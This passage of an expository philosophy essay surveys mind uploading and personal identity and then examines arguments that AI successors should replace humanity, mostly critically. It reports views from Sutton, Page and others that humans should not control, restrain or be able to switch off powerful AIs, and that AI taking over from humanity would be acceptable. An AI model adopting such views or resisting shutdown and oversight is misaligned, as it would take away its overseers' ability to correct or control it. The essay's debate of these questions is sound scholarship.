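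This difference is real, and it gives some substance to the pessimist's reply about intermediate stages. But it's still not obvious how many neurons the surgeons could replace at once before the old system stopped and a new one began. The difference also won't matter to people who care only that their memories and character continue, however that happens.

### When one person becomes two

Parfit thought that much of this dispute was about the wrong thing. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons separate the two halves of a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people wake up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because there are two of them, and neither has a better claim. So it seems that the original has not survived as either.

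On the psychological view, if only one half of the brain had survived the operation, the patient would have survived with it. As Parfit argued when he asked "how can a double success be a failure?", it would be very strange if the success of the other transplant meant that the patient died.

He concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. The patient has that continuity with both of the people who wake up, despite being identical to neither. In Weir's version with computers, if copying your mind onto one computer is as good as ordinary survival, you have no reason to dread a second copy, even if it means that neither copy is strictly you.

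This gives optimists what Chalmers considers their best reply to the argument about BioDave. They can admit that DigiDave is not Dave and still say that Dave has everything he should want from survival. Chalmers notes that it raises uncomfortable questions about rights, since two people with Dave's past could both claim his house.

Suppose BioDave gets up from the scanner and a doctor tells him he has an hour to live. If Parfit is right, BioDave should be nearly as calm as someone who is about to forget the past hour, because DigiDave has all his memories from before the scan and will carry out his plans. Most people in BioDave's position would probably be terrified. Their terror might be a mistake that evolution built into us, or evidence that Parfit left something out.

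The case of the divided brain also does not show that an upload has what matters. Each half is still living tissue from the patient's own brain. Someone could accept that identity isn't what matters but still think that keeping at least part of the same brain is. To be as content with an upload as with ordinary survival, the woman needs to believe that she can do without both identity and her brain.

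### The transhumanist's dilemma

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Weir argues that many of them rely on two incompatible views of identity. They argue for uploading by appealing to the tragedy of dying and the joy of living on. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, describes a blissful future life and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". But they explain how uploading could work by saying that a person is a pattern of memories and character.

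According to Weir, if people are only patterns, survival lacks most of the importance that makes death seem terrible. If survival does have that importance, it comes from a further fact about who we are, and we have no good reason to think a computer copy would preserve that fact.

Weir follows Parfit in arguing that survival matters less if people are patterns. One reason is the case of the two computers. Another is that someone has to decide how much continuity is enough for "the same person", and nothing important should depend on a partly arbitrary decision. Weir reads Parfit as saying that we may care about the continuities themselves, but much less than people usually care about their own futures, and less still as the connections weaken.

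The philosopher Ernest Sosa thinks this reasoning is backwards. Someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should start to love such solids, not stop loving cubes. Likewise, if survival turns out to be psychological continuity, we should value psychological continuity. Weir answers with the example of a person who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably stop caring about it.

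She can stop, but she would have no reason to if she had loved it for its colour. So it matters why people value survival. Some may value it because they think they have a soul. Many others have never believed in one and still look forward to next summer. Weir could say that they haven't thought through what they believe, but he would need to show that their hopes depend on a further fact.

David Lewis tried to defend the ordinary importance of survival by saying that two people existed all along. Before the double upload they share a body and a mind, like two roads that run together before they fork, and afterwards each has their own computer. Parfit objected that if one computer breaks soon afterwards, one of these people dies, although someone psychologically continuous with that person lives on. Lewis conceded that before the split, a person could rationally want only that someone continuous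 with them live on, not that they themselves do.

This side of Weir's dilemma has a simpler problem. If people are patterns, ordinary survival is also the continuation of a pattern, so the woman is connected to herself next year in the same way she would be connected to a good upload. If that connection gives her only a modest reason to upload, it also gives her only a modest reason to take her medicine or get out of the way of a bus. To prefer uploading to death, she only needs to care about the upload's future as much as she reasonably cares about her own next year, even if survival has no deep importance.

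The dilemma weakens the grander promises more. If death is not as great an evil as most transhumanists say, saving people from it is less urgent. And if we have less reason to care about a future self as our connections to it weaken, we have the most reason to upload when uploading changes us very little. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if each step kept enough continuity with the last. Yet after many such steps, the being who enjoys Bostrom's utopia might share almost nothing with the woman who agreed to the first step. Weir concludes that people who value continuity should prefer conservative enhancements, and this seems right even if the rest of his argument fails.

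A transhumanist could instead accept a further fact about identity. Survival would then matter as much as most people think, but nobody would know how to bring it about. A soul might move from the brain to the computer, but nothing suggests that it would. Some writers hope that a superintelligent machine will work out which procedures people would survive. Weir replies that more computing power won't help, because on this view the answer doesn't follow from any physical or psychological facts.

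By the same reasoning, we can't prove that we survive a night's sleep. But the person who wakes up at least has the same living brain, and most people who believe in a further fact would expect it to stay with that brain. Someone who holds this view has good reason to avoid destructive uploading and some reason to worry about gradual uploading.

People might also upload without expecting to survive, because they want someone to carry on their projects and remember what they remember, just as some people want humanity to continue without expecting to see it. Weir finds the idea of leaving digital replicas of himself unsettling and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. This is partly a matter of taste, but he is probably right that leaving a replica would appeal to fewer people than escaping death.

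### What philosophers and brain preservers believe

In 2020 the PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers whether someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would survive. Of about 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die, and 27.5% the view that they would survive. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey. The organisers put this question to a random sixth of these and let the others choose whether to answer it, so those who chose to may have been unusually interested in the subject.

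The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. Opinion was more evenly divided, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival among nearly 1,600 answers, probably because the teletransporter builds another living brain rather than a computer emulation. Only 33% of those who answered a question about theories of consciousness favoured functionalism, and a philosopher who thinks an emulation would feel nothing has a reason to call uploading death. The 54.2% figure therefore does not measure how many philosophers think that a *conscious* upload would be someone else.

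In a 2020 survey of philosophers, the psychological view was the most popular theory of personal identity, at 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for the further-fact view. In an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, from 2009, these theories were closely tied to opinions about copying. Chalmers reports that supporters of the psychological view favoured the answer that a person survives a teletransporter over the answer that the person dies, by 67% to 22%. Supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%, as did supporters of the further-fact view by 47% to 33%.

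People who work on preserving the dead for later revival are much more hopeful. For McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited answered a questionnaire. The question about uploading asked them to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, on brain-like hardware if necessary:

- 13 mostly or fully expected it to be a revival in which their experience continued.
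- 3 leaned towards that view.
- 1 was unsure.
- 1 leaned against it.
- 4 mostly or fully expected that it would not be a revival.

Of the 22 practitioners, 73% at least leaned towards the view that emulation would revive a person. Another 23% doubted it, even though the practitioners had chosen to work in a field that depends on some form of revival being possible and, on average, thought emulation was the method most likely to work for people preserved by 2025. With so few people, one changed answer would move these figures by nearly five percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues also mention a survey of people interested in cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at low temperature, in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

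Supporters of emulation also disagree about copies. Some think each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so switching one off would kill someone. Others think it is sometimes acceptable to create and delete copies, as long as the memories survive.

One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to learn it was running on a computer. If we asked emulations whether they were the same person, their answers would mainly reflect what the originals had believed.

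## What is the case for letting artificial successors replace humanity?

Most people want humanity to survive, but some philosophers and technologists think it should make way for something better. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller (2017) argues that once we can build artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. He finds "something selfish" in the fear of what such creatures might mean for our species.

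### Shiller's two assumptions

Shiller first assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways we wish. The relevant traits might include consciousness, emotion, creativity, free will, close relationships, and philosophical or religious insight. With the right design, he writes, artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy the beauty of a theorem.

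Shiller expects readers to doubt the part about consciousness most, and defends it only briefly, in a footnote. Engineers are getting better at building devices that do what neurons do. If they combined enough of these in the right structures, the result would act as we do, and we would feel considerable pressure to believe that it had experiences like ours. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons gives this claim little support, because it covers only exact functional copies of a conscious brain. Creatures designed to improve on us would presumably be organised differently, so they might feel nothing even if Chalmers is right.

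The second assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out human faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, our joints ache, our minds grow duller and we die. We also want things we can't have, act against our own interests, treat each other cruelly and hold arbitrary biases against outsiders. Shiller thinks these faults belong to our species and not to intelligent beings in general, so our creations could be wise, caring, loyal, emotionally stable and "eternally healthy".

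### What we owe to people who don't exist yet

Suppose a government decides to keep burning coal. Over the next century, its decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Eventually, no one alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. These people suffer from heat and floods, but if their lives are still worth living, they can't say the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem.

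Most people would still call the policy wrong. Shiller captures this judgement in his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, the principle that we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who those generations will be. His argument for replacement relies on a matching Future Beneficence Principle, that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so by sacrificing comparatively little ourselves, again even if this changes who they will be.

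Someone might accept the principle about harm but reject the one about benefits, because harming people seems worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this difference is hard to make out when our choices determine who exists. Such choices don't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. They only determine whether a better-off or a worse-off group exists, so a rule against choosing the worse-off group is also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. He is also suspicious of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. He thinks doing harm seems worse partly because people confuse this distinction with the one between intending harm and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles involves intentions.

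A critic could instead compare our choices with the future we are already heading toward. On this view, we must not make the future worse than that, but we have no duty to make it better. Shiller answers that there may be no such default future when so much depends on what we choose. That answer seems weak in the case he cares about, because humanity's obvious default is to go on having children.

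His other argument is that almost every large policy will do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything. He is right that benefits must count for something, but it doesn't follow that they count as much as harms. He may not need them to count equally. He thinks we might be able to create a utopia that lasts indefinitely, and a benefit that large could outweigh a modest harm to us even if we discounted it heavily.

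### Artificial children

Shiller then draws a parallel with procreative beneficence, a principle the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued for in 2001. It holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Savulescu had in mind medical choices in ordinary reproduction, but Shiller applies the principle to the choice between a human child and an artificial one. If the artificial child would have the better life, the principle seems to favour it. Shiller considers it morally irrelevant that this child is made of silicon and has no biological parents. He prefers to rely on his own principle because it counts the benefits to every later generation as well as the next one.

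The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human lives are much less good than lives could be.
2. Well-designed artificial creatures could have lives much closer to the best possible.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on these creatures than on humans.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low.
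5. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and use the resources to create and sustain them.

Shiller rules out forcing this on anyone, and he is not asking anyone to commit suicide. One generation could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have to live in reasonable comfort, since his principle applies only when the sacrifice for us is small. He thinks they need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny.

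He also leaves open whether we would have a duty to do any of this. People may have a right to choose what kind of children to have, and he does not want to stop anyone from having human ones. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote he adds that the case for replacing all other animal life is about as plausible, because wild animals suffer so much.

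These limits make the proposal more humane, but they also make extinction unlikely. If everyone remains free to have human children, some people will, and so will some of their descendants. Humanity would die out only if every community eventually chose to stop. Even those who agreed might suffer, since for many people, never having a human child or grandchild would be one of the greatest losses of their lives. Perhaps they would love artificial children just as much, but Shiller gives no evidence of this.

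### Imperfection, medicine and pandas

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes our lives better, because an achievement means more when we might have failed. He grants that lives go better with some obstacles, but he doubts that evolution happened to give us the best number of them. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value financial stability later. If some imperfections are good, designers could include them by giving their creatures, for example, a limited lifespan, a gambling problem or a tendency to fail in love.

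The second objection is that we should use medicine and genetics to perfect humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start again than to repair a body that nobody designed to be repaired. Many of our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, and removing one fault might cause a worse problem elsewhere. This prediction about the two technologies could turn out to be wrong.

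He adds that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. This argument goes further than the rest of his case, because it does not depend on human lives being worse. If humans and artificial creatures were equally happy but the creatures used fewer resources, he would still favour the creatures, since the planet could support more of them.

The third objection compares humanity to gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales, which we try to preserve because they add to the world's diversity. Shiller accepts that filling the Earth with identical artificial creatures would lose something of value. But humans differ only within narrow limits, and designers could create a much wider variety of minds. Humans have also done enormous damage to natural diversity, and a smaller or more efficient population could return much of the Earth to nature. He suggests it may even be unfair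 to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied.

Finally, he says we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. He concedes more here than he suggests, because the human race would then survive. His argument about resources supports having far fewer humans, but he would need a further reason for having none. A surviving community would also preserve anything valuable that the designers had failed to include in humanity's successors.

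### Who chooses the traits?

Shiller assumes that designers could build a mind with any morally relevant trait they wanted. They would still have to know which traits are relevant, and he says little about that. He lists only traits that "might" be relevant, and his argument doesn't show that the list is complete.

Designers might leave out grief because it is painful. But in humans, the capacity to grieve may be linked to the capacity to love someone who could not be replaced. If so, removing grief could also remove that kind of love. The new creatures would still be kind to one another, and no death would trouble them. They would score well on every measure of well-being their designers had thought of and have no reason to complain. Whether grief and love are connected in this way is an open question, but the designers would need the answer before they started.

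The second assumption raises the same difficulty. Shiller wants successors to be loyal but free of arbitrary biases based on group membership, and loyalty involves favouring some people over others. There is probably a difference between a good friend and a bigot that designers could respect, but they would have to identify it. Likewise, when Shiller says that artificial lives could have "just the perfect amount of imperfection", he assumes that someone would know the amount.

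Nobody tells parents to wait until they know these things, but parents don't have to specify what makes a child human. The child grows from human cells, usually among other humans, and acquires traits that nobody has identified. A designer who starts from scratch can't rely on that process to supply them.

Shiller acknowledges how much depends on his assumptions. He says that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio*, which means rejecting a premise because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. He sees three natural places to resist:

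- Artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never be able to know whether we have created one. Shiller calls this "a very reasonable stance", especially in the second form. But he warns that it leaves the moral question untouched, so anyone who relies on it may have to think again as the science improves.
- Human value may not be easy to replace. Shiller can't see what would be irreplaceable about us. Artificial creatures could not be natural, but he thinks it would be ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue.
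- We may owe little to future generations. He considers this an extreme view with few supporters.

Doubt about the list of traits draws on both of the first two replies. Someone could believe that artificial minds are possible and that everything about humans could in principle be replaced, but deny that anyone yet knows enough to do it. Shiller finds it hard to see what might be lost, but this does little to answer the doubt, since people would not see a trait they had overlooked. Other critics, as in *why i am not a successionist*, accept that successors might be better and still prefer human descendants. Their preference raises the separate question of whether we may favour our own kind.

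### Richard Sutton's inevitable succession

Outside philosophy journals, supporters of succession talk less about well-being and more about the future of the universe. One of them is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in his field. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said that we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

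In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. No government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

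Patel accepted all four claims. The last is less obvious than it looks. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent people are not generally the most powerful. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that humans would lose power, and humans might lose power without dying out. The result could also be inevitable without being good, and Sutton agreed that it could turn out well or badly.

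Sutton welcomes replacement by artificial minds because he thinks the universe is moving from replication to design. He counts four great stages: stars, planets, life and designed entities. Living things make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. We can have intelligent children, for example, but we don't know how their intelligence works. We will understand the minds we design, so we will be able to change them in new ways and at new speeds. Sutton sees this as a great advance, but designers may leave out whatever they don't understand.

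Sutton said we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified that "they're not us". Patel answered that kinship alone is no comfort, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their lives in detail. Sutton asked whether any universal values existed that everyone could agree on, but he agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That condition may mean little if succession is inevitable, since people can't refuse something that will happen whatever they decide.

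Elsewhere Sutton has used the same comparison to argue against control. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that he said treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. In an essay in the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He added that he thought humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He did not say what would make one universe better than another, and without knowing that, nobody could tell whether humans were holding it back.

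### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. The notes to his podcast *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* describe a search for the kinds of minds that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

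Faggella told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. He mocked the alternative as tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

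The image of the flame and the torch depends on separating consciousness, the thing to be saved, from everything else about us, which only carries it. On this view, friendship and music matter only if they count as part of the flame. The argument also requires that an AI can be conscious. Faggella's condition that the successor must be worthy is a safeguard against handing the world to just any powerful machine, but someone would have to define worthiness and then check whether a particular machine had it.

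Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, though attendance does not imply agreement. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because developers had trained AIs on human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Such training might let successors inherit human traits that nobody has listed. But a machine could learn only what people's words reveal, the same limit that applies to copying a woman from her diary. The link with human writing will also weaken if AI develops as Sutton expects in his talk, with future systems learning mainly from their own experience and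 not from human data.

### Verdon and effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its followers want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion" based on "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't prefer intelligence made of living tissue.

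His argument starts from physics. He writes that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and sustain itself, as living things do. He concludes that futures are more likely if matter in them has become better at capturing usable energy and turning it into entropy, or disorder. One aim of e/acc is to speed up this process.

Even if the physics is right, that doesn't mean we should help. A wildfire also turns usable energy into entropy, but that gives us no reason to start one. Shiller's argument at least requires the successors to be conscious and live well. A civilisation could capture vast amounts of energy without anyone in it being conscious or happy, so energy is a poor measure of whether anything that matters has survived.

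The movement's influential admirers include the investor Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator and put "e/acc" in his social media profile. But people can want faster technological progress without wanting humans to disappear. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". In May 2026 he wrote that his company wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them", as Torres (2026) reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

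### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

The best-known argument about replacement took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quoting a Wall Street Journal essay, says Page thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that we should let the best minds win. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", unjustified favouring of one's own species. This is other people's account of a party conversation, so it is weak evidence of what Page believes today.

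Shiller makes a similar accusation more gently, saying that our attachment to our own existence biases us in favour of our species, as it does in favour of our race or sex. The comparison supports giving conscious machines' interests fair consideration, but it doesn't show that humans should make way for them. Campaigners against racism wanted equal treatment for people of every race, and did not ask any race to die out for another's benefit.

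Musk's own position has become less clear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't quite say that, because humans could launch superintelligence and still be around afterwards, although a bootloader has nothing more to do once the main system is running.

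Nobody has measured how many people hold such views. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that they were few but had great influence. The number also depends on whom one counts. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label leaves out people who reject purely artificial successors but want uploaded or otherwise transformed humans to replace our biological species.

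Others expect AI to rule us without replacing us. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligent machine, preferably a benevolent one. He didn't want this, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Humans would still exist in such a future, which would avoid the loss Shiller's critics fear most, but people who think making our own decisions is essential to human life would still object.

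### A comforting belief

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they are helping to speed it up. They also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect and catastrophe is a frightening one, and both conflict with a long experience of technology making life better.

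Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this tension to do well. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good even if no humans live to see it. To support such a view, people can already draw on disgust at human cruelty, the history of extending rights to excluded groups, and the idea that AIs are our children. One of Kulveit's examples is Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth.

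The explanation is plausible, but the essay offers no data to test it. Kulveit says the tension should be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI. If so, surveys should show that people become more sympathetic to succession after they join an AI company, not just that sympathetic people are more likely to join. One commenter suggested that most successionists assume progress is good and so never feel fear or sadness about AI, in which case they would have no tension to relieve.

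Another reader complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it does. He says early on that he won't examine whether the ideas are true. He considers them false and dangerous, but leaves most of his reasons to a short appendix. One reason is that we don't fully understand consciousness, meaning or value, so replacing humanity could destroy things we don't yet understand.

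Knowing why people hold a belief can still affect how much weight to give their opinion. If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was a good idea, the support of some eminent ones is weak evidence for it. This doesn't affect Shiller's argument, which doesn't rely on anyone's authority. Shiller similarly explains resistance to his conclusion by saying that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally hesitate to accept it. Most of us would find it comforting to believe that humanity is irreplaceable, but that comfort is no reason to accept or reject the belief.

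## Do humans have value that better successors could not carry on?

Suppose Shiller's plan succeeds. The successors are conscious, they love one another, and their lives go better than any human life ever has. The last humans chose not to have human children and died comfortably of old age. Many people would still feel that something terrible had happened. The deaths alone can't explain this, because billions of people will die even if humanity goes on, as Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. The difference is that other humans will outlive those people, whereas only the successors outlive the last humans in Shiller's future.

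Whether that matters depends on what we value about humans. We can value them as bearers of good things, such as happiness, knowledge and friendship. On that view, anything with as much of these goods would do just as well, and anything with more would be better. We can also value humans as the particular beings they are, as most parents value their children. If a man's daughter vanished overnight, finding a happier and cleverer girl in her bed would not console him, even if the girl loved him. Shiller compares how much well-being humans and artificial creatures would get from the same land and energy, which mostly treats both as bearers of good things.

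### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He gave the example of a fine statue that someone would have to destroy to make a slightly better one. He thought that anyone who made this exchange happily would be valuing only the first statue's beauty and not the statue itself. He also used the example of All Souls, his Oxford college, which has no undergraduates. If it admitted some, it might educate more people, but it would no longer be quite the college its members cherish.

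Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for this bias. A thing can have value as the particular thing it is, it can matter to people because of their relationship with it, and we should accept some things as given and not try to improve them. All three could apply to humanity, which has a particular history, is ours, and was here before anyone could choose its design.

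*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples fit ordinary theories of value as well as they fit his view. For instance, the old statue's history might make it more valuable than it looks, in which case the exchange was a bad one.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things themselves and not just the value they hold, but doubts that this is enough to show that we should keep them. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while getting another of her dresses that you value just as much. You may have little to regret, even though you never valued either dress merely as a means to something else. We also willingly give up a pleasant sensation for a slightly better one, and nobody tries to make sandcastles last forever.

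Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when its survival is good *for it*. This explains why we shouldn't kill a happy person to make room for a happier one. Death would be bad for the first person, but the second would miss nothing by never existing.

Shiller's plan, however, doesn't kill anyone. The humans alive today would live out their lives, and those who would have come after them would never exist and so can't be worse off. A conservative therefore has to find something else that exists now and would be lost, and the obvious candidate is humanity itself. Nebel is inclined to think that friendships, ecosystems and works of art can fare well or badly, as people can.

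### Humanity as something valuable in itself

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. He contrasts this with the view that we should ensure humanity's survival in order to maximise the number of happy lives. Artificial creatures could have happy lives, perhaps with fewer resources than we need, but replacing humanity with them would not sustain it.

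Even if something is valuable for its own sake, it may be acceptable to exchange it, as Diana's dresses show. A reader who accepts Frick's argument therefore needs a further reason to oppose replacing humanity, either something like Cohen's bias toward existing valuable things or an argument that nothing else could be as valuable as humanity.

It is also unclear what humanity is. *'Humanity'* observes that writers like Frick almost make it sound like a corporate entity independent of individual humans. Frick imagines that humans continue to exist but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any earlier one. He says the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

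That seems right, but it makes Frick's view harder to use against replacement. If a large part of humanity is the memory and culture that each generation passes on, then artificial children who learned our songs and looked after our graves might preserve more of it than biological humans who had forgotten everything. Frick's scenario suggests that the survival of the species is not enough if its culture is lost, but it leaves open whether artificial successors who carried on that culture would be enough.

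### Work that needs someone to come after

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He also considered a world in which everyone has become infertile. He thought that people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they now do, even though their own lives would be no shorter.

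An essay in the New Statesman (2020) gives examples of how our projects depend on future people. Medical researchers and political activists often work towards goals they don't expect to see achieved. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion get part of their meaning from a history that the people who practise them expect to continue. Other activities are valuable because they help pass on wisdom and traditions.

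Shiller's last generation would be in much the same position as the people in the infertile world. This is a problem for his argument, because his principle that we should benefit future generations applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. If the last humans came to find their research, politics and art pointless, they would have given up a great deal.

But the last humans would have successors, and for some projects it may be enough that someone carries them on. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to an artificial student. Cancer research, though, would have no purpose for beings who never get cancer, and a priest might doubt that the sacraments were meant for machines. Scheffler's argument is also partly a prediction about how people would feel, and people who knew and liked their successors might go on working contentedly.

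Scheffler also defends a form of conservatism, which Nebel discusses. On his view, we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we actually value. Valuing something requires being attached to it, and we can only become attached to things we are acquainted with. We therefore can't yet value artificial successors as we value one another. But people can grow attached to a replacement, so after several generations of living together, humans might have as much reason to preserve the successors as to preserve humanity. The view also implies that if everyone stopped caring about humanity, nobody would have this reason to preserve it. Nebel finds that kind of result hard to accept, because we would have reason to save a great work of art even if no one appreciated it.

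### Important to whom?

Bernard Williams defended special concern for human beings in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". In the University of Oregon's announcement of the lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, he says that philosophers who compare this concern to racism or sexism are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out Williams's argument that the universe has no point of view, so it makes no sense to ask whether humans are important to it. Humans are important to us, and we can act on that without claiming that they are important to the universe. Critics say that we should care about traits such as rationality or self-awareness in any species that has them. Williams asks why those traits matter. If they matter because we value them, we value human beings too. If critics instead answer that a world containing those traits is "simply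 better", they are again assuming that the universe has a point of view.

This is a good reply to Sutton's suggestion that humans might be holding the universe back, but a weaker one to someone who cares about well-being. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. They can treat the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics, without appealing to the cosmos. Shiller could say the same about happiness. Williams would have to answer that concern for happiness has no firmer foundation than concern for humans. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us which should take priority when they conflict.

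Williams also imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are and conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. He thought humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as an ethnic or cultural group might resist a stronger one that wanted to dominate or assimilate it. People who care only about traits would find it harder to resist, because their reluctance would seem to them like another self-serving prejudice.

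The example is convincing partly because the aliens are a threat, and people may defend themselves against threats without any special loyalty to their species. Shiller's proposal is more like aliens asking us, without threatening us, to stop having children so that theirs could use the planet. Refusing would still make sense, but it is less obvious that everyone who agreed would be a traitor.

### Preferring one's own kind

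In *why i am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family. She doesn't claim that humans have some value that machines must lack, and accepts that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to philosophies that give this preference no weight. In the comments, she adds that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. She does, however, expect most people to share her wish for humanity to continue, and hopes to work with them.

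Panickssery says biology hardwired this preference into her. One reader answered that biology had also given him a strong urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an instinct doesn't justify it. But Panickssery can reply that she endorses her love for her family on reflection, while he doesn't endorse his aggression.

The charge of speciesism is more serious. A racist could also say that he prefers his own kind, that the preference is natural, and that he wants the future to belong to people who look like him. Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Shiller borrowed, similarly argues against Williams that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in exactly the way Williams treats humanity. Grau notes that Savulescu also considers species membership arbitrary.

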